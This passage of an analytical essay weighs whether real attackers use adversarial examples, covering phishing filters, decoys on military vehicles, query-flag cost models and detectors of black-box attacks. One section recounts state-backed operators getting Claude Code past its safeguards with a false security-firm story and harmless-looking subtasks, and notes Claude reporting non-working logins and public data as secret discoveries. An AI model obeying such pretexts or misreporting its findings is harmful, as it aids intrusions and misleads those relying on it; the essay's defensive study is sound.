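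In tests on recorded speech, simple tricks did better than an adversarial example. A model identified Mandarin speakers with 82 percent accuracy. A well-known adversarial attack lowered this to 70 percent, while adding static lowered it to 56 percent and slightly reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison put the adversarial attack at a disadvantage because it targeted a transcription model, not the one that identified speakers. But the attack also failed when the team sent the recording by radio. The team noted that newer attacks on speech software had worked over the air 70 to 100 percent of the time, typically in quiet rooms, and might be approaching practical use.

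The team also tried to reproduce attacks from academic papers. It succeeded with many but failed with some, and suspected that the inventors of those attacks had published only their best examples. An enemy choosing a method from the same papers would have to reproduce it before relying on it.

### Tyres on parked bombers

In 2023 Russia began laying old tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* described this at the time as a cheap improvisation of unknown value. The War Zone argued that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored images of the target, though some observers thought they were a physical shield.

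Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported that explanation in September 2024. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, she said that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. She was speaking about models in general and gave no figures for any missile used in Ukraine. She was more concerned about how long it takes to respond, because if retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

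Ukraine struck several bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. One of the bases was Olenya, where DroneXL (2024) had reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of some bombers. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) found tyres on the wings of at least one targeted aircraft. Ukraine said it had hit more than 40 aircraft, while the lowest confirmed count, according to Lawfare, was eight Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane.

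The tyres didn't save those aircraft, but the raid was a poor test of whether tyres confuse software. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that people flew the drones remotely over Russian mobile networks, and a person can recognise a bomber under tyres. Software, perhaps trained on old Soviet aircraft in Ukrainian museums, may have helped the pilots find weak points, but Ukraine has not confirmed that.

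Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, and both sides have used physical decoys, Ukraine more than Russia. The War Zone gives no figures for how often these decoys worked. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned that an inflatable aircraft is no longer enough, because modern algorithms will filter out a decoy that doesn't also imitate a real aircraft's signals and routine.

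A decoy can be useful even if it doesn't always work. Suppose a missile arrives over one bomber and two silhouettes. If it can't distinguish them, it hits the bomber a third of the time. If it can distinguish them half the time and otherwise picks at random, it hits the bomber two-thirds of the time, which is still better for Russia than a certain hit. But over the longer term, Zhang and colleagues point out, each decoy the enemy discovers becomes a training example for its software.

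### Striped trucks

Ukraine has since put more image recognition on its drones. *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* (Khomenko) describes footage published on 13 April of a drone with automated targeting striking Russian trucks. By 1 June 2026, Newdick had seen pictures of Russian army trucks covered in white stripes or leaf-like swirls, even on the wheels (*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, 2026). The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that Britain's Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

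Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the painted trucks no longer look like the images the software was trained on. He expects any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, after which Russia could change the paint. Newdick adds that drones could be trained to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The paint would then make the trucks easier to find than if they were unpainted.

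There is little evidence on whether the paint works. A Ukrainian drone commander, Mykola Kolesnyk, said on 3 June that his side would hit the vehicles however Russia painted them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. He has an obvious interest in saying so. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says that the effect depends on the quality of the cameras and algorithms, and on whether the drones also have thermal cameras. None of these accounts compares losses of painted and unpainted trucks. Videos of burning striped trucks would not show whether the paint works either, because they leave out any trucks that the drones overlooked.

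Newdick observes that the painted stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to people, so they make sense only where human pilots are unlikely to be watching. Suppose a plain truck has a 10 percent chance of being hit on a trip, whether a person or a computer chooses the targets, and stripes lower that chance to 5 percent when a computer chooses but raise it to 20 percent when a person does. The stripes then reduce the overall risk only if computers choose the targets on more than two-thirds of trips. A driver who doesn't know which kind of drone is overhead can't tell whether the stripes are helping.

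### Adding a disguise or relying on it

Armies with much to lose have used tricks against image recognition without good evidence that the tricks work. This is consistent with the argument about cautious attackers, because a failed trick adds little to an army's losses.

A bomber parked on a known air base is a target with or without tyres, so if the tyres fail to confuse a missile, Russia may lose the bomber, but it would have lost it anyway. Failure wastes only the work of putting the tyres on and taking them off, so the break-even success rate is close to zero. CSIS puts the price of an A-50 radar plane at about $350 million. Even if covering one cost $35,000, the tyres would pay for themselves if they lowered its chance of destruction by one in 10,000.

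A launcher that the enemy hasn't found may be safer staying hidden than relying on a printed pattern to fool image recognition. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed each day while it stays under a net in a wood. If its crew instead parked in the open with a pattern that hid it on 80 percent of days, and the enemy destroyed it whenever the pattern failed, the daily risk would rise to 20 percent. The pattern would have to work on more than 95 percent of days to be safer than the wood. The crew might still accept a higher risk if leaving the wood gained them something important, such as a chance to fire sooner.

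The crew could also use both the net and the pattern. If they fail independently, the daily risk falls to 1 percent. But someone might notice a bright pattern through a gap in the net where they would otherwise have seen only leaves. The pattern is worth adding if it costs little and doesn't make the launcher easier for people to find.

Ordinary cover, like a blended passport photo, can be checked in advance, since a crew can fly its own drone overhead, but the crew can't check a pattern meant for the enemy's software. But image recognition may be making ordinary cover less dependable. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) reports a Russian Telegram channel's claim that Russian drones with AI can find vehicles even under trees. The channel has a reason to overstate what Russian weapons can do, but if it is right, the wood no longer offers 95 percent safety,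 and a pattern would not have to be as reliable to compete with it.

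## Online filters, where most failures are cheap

A phisher sets up a web page that imitates a bank or a delivery company to collect passwords. If a filter blocks the page, the phisher loses a web address and a little time, and can put up another the same day. Phishers can therefore use methods that often fail. If fear of failure is the main reason attackers avoid computed adversarial examples, phishers should be using them freely.

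### Blurry logos and odd lettering

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, found no sign that real attackers use gradients. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's output, and attacks such as PGD depend on it. The team first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. It then asked a security company for data from a phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the team reports, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand.

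The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team looked more closely at 100 others. Of these, 25 showed the company's name in an unusual style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping and 3 used masking, according to counts reprinted in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). Some of this may not have been deliberate, since careless copying can also blur a logo.

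Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no attacker used gradients. Their sample may also have missed the best attacks. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a commercial detector of this kind. It blocks pages that it confidently matches to a brand they don't belong to, accepts pages that resemble no known brand, and sends the cases in between to a person. The detector would accept a very good adversarial page, so that page would never be among the cases that the experts sorted.

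Later work partly fills this gap. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) covers 6,000 detection failures, which should include pages that a detector confidently accepted. Attackers again used fairly simple methods, such as leaving out the logo, which was enough to defeat detectors that identify a brand by its logo. But the researchers sorted the failures by eye, so they might have missed computed changes to a few pixels.

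*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that watches networks for intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. It relies on Apruzzese for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Attackers who don't compute gradients may therefore still be searching for a model's errors.

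On the available evidence, attackers with little to lose also mostly use simple tricks. This weakens one kind of support for the argument about cautious attackers. If spies and armies also avoid computed adversarial examples, it may be because something easier works, as it does for phishers.

### Fooling the victim as well

A phishing page has to get past a filter and then fool a person, and a change that helps it evade the filter can make the person more likely to notice it. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people who knew the study was about phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among genuine ones, and half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Of the four alterations the researchers made themselves, three fooled people about as often as unaltered phishing pages did, but people noticed the fourth, added typos, more easily. People also recognised real phishing pages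 that had evaded a commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages.

Suppose an alteration raises a page's chance of passing the filter from 20 to 60 percent but halves the share of visitors it fools, from 30 to 15 percent. The phisher gets three times as many pages through but only 50 percent more victims. Draganovic and colleagues tested 126 people without warning them about phishing. A few well-made pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most of the pages that evaded the filter and were supplied by the security company were poorly made.

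### Showing the filter a different page

Phishers can avoid the trade-off by cloaking, which means showing the filter a harmless page and the victim the phishing page. The site may, for example, wait for a click or check whether its visitor behaves like an automated scanner. In 2021 *CrawlPhish* reported that the share of phishing sites with cloaking in their code grew from 23 to 34 percent during the study. Cloaking counts as an evasion attack because it changes the system's input, but it requires no knowledge of the model and can work against any model that never receives the phishing content.

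Cloaking still leaves traces outside the page. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) describes a system that looks for web addresses with shared infrastructure. Starting from 600 addresses that were hard to judge, its rules found 192,407 more in six months, 92 percent of which were later flagged as malicious by at least one security scanner. Phishing pages are cheap partly because phishers reuse infrastructure, but that reuse can let one discovery expose many pages. The system works poorly against phishers who use throwaway infrastructure, which makes each page more expensive but reduces what they lose when a filter catches one.

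### Spam filters that give no answer

Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, makes it hard for a spammer to know what failed. A spammer has to get past four layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other methods. The first layers mainly stop attacks that depend on sending large numbers of requests, and few posts reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Any response may come late and without a reason, so a spammer who loses an account may not know which post was responsible. An attack that adjusts each attempt to the model's last answer would therefore have little information to use.

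In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past detectors with as few queries as possible. They could see the detectors' answers, which Facebook withholds. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners saved queries by taking more time, so a phisher in a hurry might have preferred the third-place team's method.

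Research papers seldom count such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, commented that the expensive part of a criminal's work is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing an adversarial example.

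### What a flag costs

An attacker who can keep trying does not automatically need a lower success rate. If each attempt succeeds with the same chance *p*, the attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before succeeding. With a loss of *L* for each failure and a gain of *G* at the end, trying is worthwhile when

$$L\,\frac{1-p}{p}<G,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

The break-even success rate is the same as for a single attempt. If a blocked message costs a spammer a one-dollar account and a success brings in 199 dollars, the spammer breaks even with one success in 200 attempts. If the platform raises the cost of an account to 20 dollars, the spammer needs about one in 11.

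Some systems impose no penalty for failed attempts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Proofpoint, an email security company that attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it a large number of emails, trained a surrogate model on the scores and designed messages against it in private. The tax-invoice fraudsters who fooled face verification in China also seem to have had unlimited attempts without a penalty.

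A social media platform is less forgiving. It may suspend or close an account that keeps uploading forbidden pictures, so a flagged query costs more than an ordinary one. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here *Q*<sub>total</sub> is the number of queries, *c*₀ is the base cost of each one, *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> is the number that the filter flags, and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the extra cost of a flag. Earlier researchers had tried to reduce only the total. In all the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model flagged half or more of the queries:

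| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall size | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | Overall size | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall size | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall size | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to a pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change to a pixel | 328 | 244 (74%) |

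These are medians for disguising one picture from an ordinary image classifier, where the picture's own category stood in for forbidden content. A spammer who would be flagged 953 times before getting one picture past a real filter might be better off cropping it, unless the disguised picture could be posted many times.

### When fewer flags are worth more queries

Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions of these attacks that set off fewer flags but send more queries in total. Writing the new version's numbers with a prime, it is cheaper when

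$$\frac{c_{\text{flagged}}}{c_0}>\frac{Q'_{\text{total}}-Q_{\text{total}}}{Q_{\text{flagged}}-Q'_{\text{flagged}}}$$

The stealthy version of HopSkipJump reduced flags by a factor of 1.56, from 953 to about 611, but it raised unflagged queries by a factor of about 1,419, from 799 to about 1.13 million. It sent about 3,300 extra unflagged queries for each flag it avoided, so it is better for the attacker only if a flag does more harm than that many unflagged queries.

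The stealthy version of OPT cut flags from 4,975 to 686 but sent about 352 times as many unflagged queries. It is worth using over the original OPT once a flag costs about 390 times as much as an ordinary query. But an attacker could also use ordinary HopSkipJump. Stealthy OPT saves only 267 flags compared with that attack, so a flag would have to cost about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary query to justify using it.

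Debenedetti and colleagues used Facebook's and Twitter's rules to estimate how much more a flagged query costs an attacker than an ordinary one. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them put 1,000 photographs in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. The researchers guessed from these rules that the ratio was between 1,000 and 10,000. At 1,000, stealthy HopSkipJump would cost about 83 percent more than the ordinary version, and at 10,000 it would cost about 24 percent less. An attacker would have to know the platform's penalties quite well to choose between them.

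The choice is much easier with RayS. Debenedetti and colleagues ran it against a commercial detector of sexual images. The ordinary version needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The stealthy version needed 311, and the detector flagged 79. Because the stealthy version avoids 93 flags with 86 extra queries, it is the better choice even if a flag adds only about as much as the base cost of a query.

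The detector imposed no penalty for flagged pictures, but Debenedetti and colleagues calculated how many accounts an attacker would need under rules like Facebook's. If each account could be used for seven flags, the stealthy version would need 12 accounts and the ordinary version 25. However, seven flags brought only a one-day restriction, so a patient attacker could reuse some of the accounts. The alterations were also visible, though they left the content recognisable.

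### Counting the cheap queries too

Unflagged posts can also use up an attacker's accounts. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers an attacker on X, formerly Twitter, who loses an account after ten flags and opens a new one after reaching the daily limit of 2,400 posts. A stealthy attack with 100 flagged posts and a million unflagged ones would use up 10 accounts because of the flags and about 400 because of the limit.

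In this example, a flag uses a tenth of an account and an ordinary post uses 1/2,400 of one, so a flag uses 240 times as much. That ratio is well below the 3,300 that stealthy HopSkipJump needs. On the same assumptions, ordinary HopSkipJump would use about 96 accounts and the stealthy version about 534. An attacker could also keep the accounts and wait for the limit to reset, but ten accounts would take about six weeks to send a million posts.

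Salmani and colleagues therefore let the attacker set the ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of any other query. Older attacks in effect assume that the two cost the same, while stealthy attacks assume that only flagged queries cost anything. The new method works for any ratio in between and lowered the total cost by up to 40 percent in some tests. It also did better than the stealthy attacks when only flagged queries counted, so the earlier break-even figures are specific to the attacks of 2023. An attacker still has to guess the ratio, because platforms disclose little about how their filters work.

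### A few hundred warnings

Adding up the harm from each flag in this way assumes that the hundredth flag does the attacker no more harm than the first. Eykholt and colleagues object that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then block all of the attacker's accounts at once or make the filter stricter before the attack is finished. The total harm then depends on whether the attacker alerts the defender, and cutting 172 flags by half may make no difference if 20 are enough to do so.

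They also tested how easily an attack could be detected by a system that ignores flags and only checks whether recent queries resemble one another. A black-box attack on an undefended model needed 63 queries on average. A detector called Blacklight, which compared each query with the previous 50, caught this attack before it succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, and in 87 when the model was adversarially trained. Blacklight raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary pictures and voice commands, though it might wrongly flag people who upload several shots of the same scene.

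An attacker can hide similar queries among unrelated ones. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts, the attacker beat the adversarially trained model 23 times and Blacklight caught the attack 67 times. Eykholt and colleagues report that nearly every attack succeeds with longer gaps. But the attacker has to guess how far back the detector looks, and guessing too low gives the attack away.

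This kind of monitoring is a particular problem for attacks that reduce the number of flagged queries by sending a million slightly different pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues say their measure of stealth doesn't account for it. Transfer attacks avoid it, but their success rates are hard to predict.

How much an alert matters depends on who the attacker is. A spammer working abroad under a false name loses accounts that are easy to replace. An employee who probes their company's intrusion detector may trigger as many alerts and lose their job or go to prison. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the employee would also need access to the detector, and that asking for it would look suspicious.

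### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Spies who work over the internet can be as far out of reach as spammers. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

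As with the phishing pages, the operators needed only a simple deception to get past Claude's safeguards. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

The group got into only a small number of its targets. If the number was three, the success rate was 10 percent, and the campaign was worthwhile on average as long as the loss from a failure was less than a ninth of the gain from a success. Claude's reports also sometimes listed login details that didn't work or described public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check them. CIA officers in Moscow would have been very unlikely to go to a meeting if their lookout had been this unreliable.

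After discovering the campaign, Anthropic spent about ten days working out its extent. It closed the accounts it identified, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The operators lost those accounts and probably some of the access they had gained. By disclosing the campaign, Anthropic also told other AI companies what deception to look for. It reported no arrests, and if the operators were in China and working for the state, they had little reason to expect any. The sponsor could then treat a failure as lightly as Russia treats the capture of a recruit, and it would still have its operators.

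Because the group used one company's AI for every target, one investigation could expose all thirty operations, much as one phishing page can lead investigators to thousands of others on the same infrastructure. The group either accepted this risk or didn't think of it.

The campaign shows that at least one group of state-backed spies was willing to use a method that usually failed. It doesn't show how common this is, because careless campaigns are easier to discover and this account comes from a single company. The same group might also behave differently with a target it valued more. Spies who have been reading a ministry's email for two years could lose their access by setting off one alarm, even though nobody would go to prison, so they would have good reason to keep an error-prone AI away from that network.

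## What the cases show about judging the threat

The spammer and the spy differ mainly in what they lose when an attempt fails. Real attackers also differ in other ways, some of which better explain their choice of methods.

| Case | What failure costs | Who pays | Checks to pass | Chance to rehearse | Does failure reveal intent? | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA meetings in Moscow | An agent's life, an officer's posting | Mostly the agent | KGB surveillance before each meeting | Partial, from years of watching the KGB | Yes | Go home and try another day |
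| Hired saboteurs | Prison | The recruit, hardly the sponsor | Few before the fire, a police inquiry after it | Small jobs first | Yes, though seldom the sponsor's | Petrol is already simple |
| Patterned clothes | Anything from a stare to prison | The wearer | Every camera on the route | Only with the same detector | Often | An ordinary disguise |
| Mask on the Vancouver flight | Detention, prison for helpers | Passenger and smugglers | Several people at the airport | On friends | Yes | A swapped boarding pass |
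| Morphed passport photo | A refusal, or later an arrest | Applicant, then traveller | Passport office, then each border | The likeness, but not the morph detector | Not always | Someone else's documents |
| Tyres and striped trucks | Little that wasn't already at risk | The army | Every drone overhead | Only on its own software | No, the target is plainly military | Nets, woods and hangars |
| Phishing pages | A web address | The phisher | A filter, then the victim | Yes, by trying | Yes, but from a distance | A blurry logo or cloaking |
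| Espionage through Claude | Accounts and some access | The operators, lightly | Claude's safeguards, then each network | Yes, by trying again | Yes, but out of reach | A false story, which they used |

The consequences of failure are a poor guide to which method people choose, since phishers seem to avoid computed adversarial examples about as much as spies and armies do. A better guide is how much worse off a failure leaves the person who picks the method. Russia's handlers and the group that used Claude picked unreliable methods and stayed out of reach. Russia's air force put tyres on bombers that were already targets. Rehearsal also matters, since two people can check a morphed photograph at home, and the CIA trusted its pop-up silhouette because it knew how the KGB followed cars. The Hong Kong smugglers apparently faced fewer checks by using another name only at the gate.

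High stakes do affect when people call off an attempt. CIA officers and the Hong Kong smugglers both focused on learning their odds on the day of the attempt, which may help an attacker more than a better disguise.

Some cases still fit badly. Tolkachev had the most to lose of anyone in the table, yet he kept asking for the more dangerous camera. The crews of the striped trucks risk their lives on a pattern that may not fool software and makes the trucks easier for people to see. With eight cases and six features, it is also easy to explain nearly everything, so the table is better for suggesting questions than for answering them.

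### Assessing a reported attack

A paper might report that a pattern fools a face-recognition camera 90 percent of the time. Whether the pattern is a threat depends first on who would wear it. The assessor should estimate what that person would gain by getting through (*G*) and lose by being caught (*L*), then calculate the break-even success rate, *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Next, the assessor should replace the paper's average success rate with the lowest rate among the conditions the attacker might plausibly meet, such as poor light or a different model. The assessor should then adjust that rate for every camera and guard on the way in, and finally compare the result with the best method that needs no machine learning.

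For a single attempt, the attacker's best estimate of the success rate across all conditions matters most, but published tests rarely show how common each condition is. If even the lowest success rate exceeds the break-even rate, the attack is worth attempting for cautious and reckless people alike, unless a simpler option is better. If the highest rate doesn't exceed it, the attack isn't worth attempting for anyone with those stakes. If the break-even rate falls between the two, the answer depends on how likely the bad conditions are and whether the attacker can find out about them beforehand.

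Suppose a stadium has banned a man for violence. Getting in is worth 1 to him and getting caught is worth −4, because a court would punish him for breaking the ban, so he breaks even if he succeeds 80 percent of the time. He has read a paper about patterned glasses that defeat face recognition 95 percent of the time in daylight and 60 percent under floodlights. The paper reports an average of 90 percent because most of its photographs show daylight. He has to pass two cameras and a guard who notices the glasses one time in ten. He also knows a steward who will open a side door, which works 85 percent of the time.

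| Method | Chance of getting in | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, floodlights, cameras err independently | 32% | −2.38 |
| Glasses, floodlights, cameras err together | 54% | −1.30 |
| Glasses, daylight, cameras err independently | 81% | 0.06 |
| Glasses, daylight, cameras err together | 86% | 0.28 |
| Steward's side door | 85% | 0.25 |

The glasses are a terrible choice for an evening match. For an afternoon match, they are about as good as the steward if both cameras make the same mistakes, and barely worth wearing if they don't. Someone who took the published 90 percent at face value would calculate a payoff of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the glasses were twice as good as the steward.

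The man knows when the match starts, so the floodlights shouldn't count against an afternoon attempt. An assessor who automatically picked the worst figure in the paper would underrate the threat at every afternoon match. The man can't look up which software each camera uses or how closely two faces must match before it raises an alarm. A real assessment would need test results for those as well.

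Based on the same figures, a second camera at the stadium may add no protection if it runs the same software as the first. One with different software could remove most of what the attacker gains in daylight, though neither camera would help with the steward.

When the penalty for failure is small, the price of a method can matter more than its reliability. A fan who loses only 0.1 because the guards would just send him home breaks even at a success rate of 9 percent. Even under floodlights, with the cameras making errors independently, the glasses give him an average payoff of about 0.26. Using the steward gives him about 0.84 before the bribe, so it is the better choice only if the bribe costs less than the difference of 0.58.

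Eykholt and colleagues ask similar questions about an attack presented at the USENIX security conference in 2023. A hospital employee wants to read a patient's record without setting off software that looks for odd access requests, and makes other requests first as cover. When the employee knows the whole access log, the hidden request escapes notice 77 percent of the time and the cover requests always do. When the employee knows only 30 percent of the log, the hidden request escapes notice 70 percent of the time and the cover requests 25 percent of the time.

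Even 30 percent of one week's log is nearly 25,000 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know roughly 140 of them. If a flagged cover request is enough to get the employee caught, the chance of success is at most 25 percent, and the attempt is worthwhile only if the loss from being caught is less than a third of the record's value. Few people would risk a medical career on those terms. An IT employee might know enough to do better, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that such an insider could bypass the software altogether.

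### When a robust model pays

The defender instead weighs robustness against accuracy, because a model hardened against adversarial examples usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues ask how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up for that robustness.

Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model and *z* the accuracy that the robust one gives up. A share *p* of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ, and an error on an attack costs *c*ₐ. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on anything else. The two models cost the same when

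$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=(1-A+z)\,\bigl[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\bigr]$$

Subtracting the robust model's ordinary error rate from both sides leaves *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*. The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on everyone else. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z^{*}=\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}$$

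(The simplified equation in the paper leaves out a *z*, and a later one has a minus sign where it needs a plus. Neither slip affects the paper's results for errors of equal cost.)

If both kinds of error cost the same, *z*\* equals *pA*. If the normal model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate. Few companies could meet that condition, which is partly why Raff and colleagues advise most of them against robust models.

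They also warn that the two costs are seldom equal. A customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, *z*\* becomes 0.95/1.99, or about 48 percentage points. A robust model that was right only 47 percent of the time would then be worth having. The same result holds if only one input in a million is an attack and an error on it costs a million times as much, which is closer to the case of a spy at a border.

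Real robust models do not meet the assumption that attacks have no special effect on them. In a test by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training cut an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93 to 83 percent. It raised accuracy under a PGD attack with full knowledge of the model from 2 to 52 percent, but the attack still succeeded on many pictures. On those figures, if a mistake on an attacked picture is as bad as one on an ordinary picture, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 17 percent of inputs are attacks. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as bad, about one attack in 470 inputs is enough.

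Robust models also cost more to train. According to Raff and colleagues, training one can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If that adds a million dollars, and the model handles 100 million inputs before it needs retraining, the extra cost is one cent per input. If the robust model gives up half a point of accuracy, with *A* at 95 percent, *p* at 1 percent and equal costs, each error would have to cost at least 2.22 dollars to justify using it.

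The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions to put an upper limit on *p*. If a company checks 299 decisions and finds no attack, it can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one traveller in a million was a spy, a border agency would need to check about three million travellers and find no spies. Its checks would also have to recognise a spy whom the camera had missed.

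Even a well-measured *p* describes only the attackers who came under the present defences. A bank that installs a robust model and sees the attacks stop may conclude that it wasted its money, but the attacks could return as soon as it went back to the old model. A stadium may find nobody in patterned glasses because attackers can still bribe the steward instead. The defender therefore has to estimate *p* separately for each defence it is considering, by working out what the attacker would choose to do in response.

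### Attacks that nobody sees

Courts, journalists and investigators learned of most of the cases because something went wrong, such as a fire, an arrest or a quarrel over an aeroplane seat. If simple methods fail more often, they will be overrepresented in the record.

Suppose attackers use a computed method and a simple one 1,000 times each. The computed method goes unnoticed 95 percent of the time and the simple one 50 percent. Investigators would then know of 50 computed attacks and 500 simple ones, and might conclude that 91 percent of attackers preferred simple methods when the true share was half.

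Databases of AI incidents have the same problem, because spies do not report their attacks. Raff and colleagues examined eight prominent "real-world" attacks, mostly from a collection kept by the research organisation MITRE, and only the tax fraud in China involved criminals fooling a model. Most of the others were carried out by academics or by researchers who told the company what they had found.

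Some evidence doesn't depend on the attacker's failure. Traitors inside a service, such as Ames and Howard, can reveal methods that worked. A bank that loses money knows that something got past its defenses. Researchers have studied phishing pages that detectors missed and found mostly simple tricks there too. No comparable evidence exists for border cameras or military drones, so the record is least reliable where the argument about cautious attackers leads to the strongest prediction. The lack of known cases there should lower an assessor's estimate of the threat only a little.

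### Wrong odds and cheaper rehearsals

Attackers act on their own estimates of the risk, which can be wrong. Mensah and his friends in Leyton did not know what sentence they were risking, and a man who reads only the summary of a paper on patterned glasses may think he has a 90 percent chance of success in the evening. Such mistakes make attacks more common than the break-even rate implies, but also more likely to fail. Defenders should therefore use attackers' beliefs to estimate how many attempts there will be, and the true success rate to estimate how many will get through. People can also overestimate the risk, as when a system's reputation keeps them away from cameras that would not have recognised them.

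AI agents could make careful attackers more likely to succeed. Rehearsing an attack on a model used to take a specialist, and RAND's researchers could not reproduce some of the attacks they found in academic papers. An agent that writes and runs code can try many published attacks, train the surrogate models and test the patterns under simulated light, all with little human time. This weakens any argument that relies on attackers lacking skill or patience.

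Easier rehearsal helps most when the attacker can get hold of the target. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on Cylance, an anti-virus program that used machine learning and a list of features found in harmless software. Researchers recovered the list from the product and added items from it to malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless. They could do this because anti-virus companies sell to home users, so anyone can practise on the real product without being caught. Raff and colleagues consider robust models most useful in cases like this and after data theft. In both, the attacker may have a private copy of the target. Eykholt and colleagues mention such a leak at Clearview AI, a supplier of face recognition to police forces, which left source code and security credentials on a public server.

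Without a copy of the target system, an agent has to practise on a stand-in or probe the real one. Practice on a stand-in can mislead, and probing can give the attacker away. Eykholt and colleagues note, however, that an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts so that no single account looked suspicious. The defender would then have to compare each query with those of all other users. Software can easily run hundreds of accounts, which would be tedious for a person, so agents may make this tactic more common.

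An agent still can't compute which camera is over a particular gate tonight, and that may be most of the uncertainty for a traveller who has only one attempt.

### Closing the easier routes

A defender who takes the stop-sign argument seriously will fix the simple weaknesses first. The attacker then has to choose among those that remain. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists the ways adversaries respond to a new defence. They may change their tactic or target, hide from the defence, go around it, attack it or put up with it.

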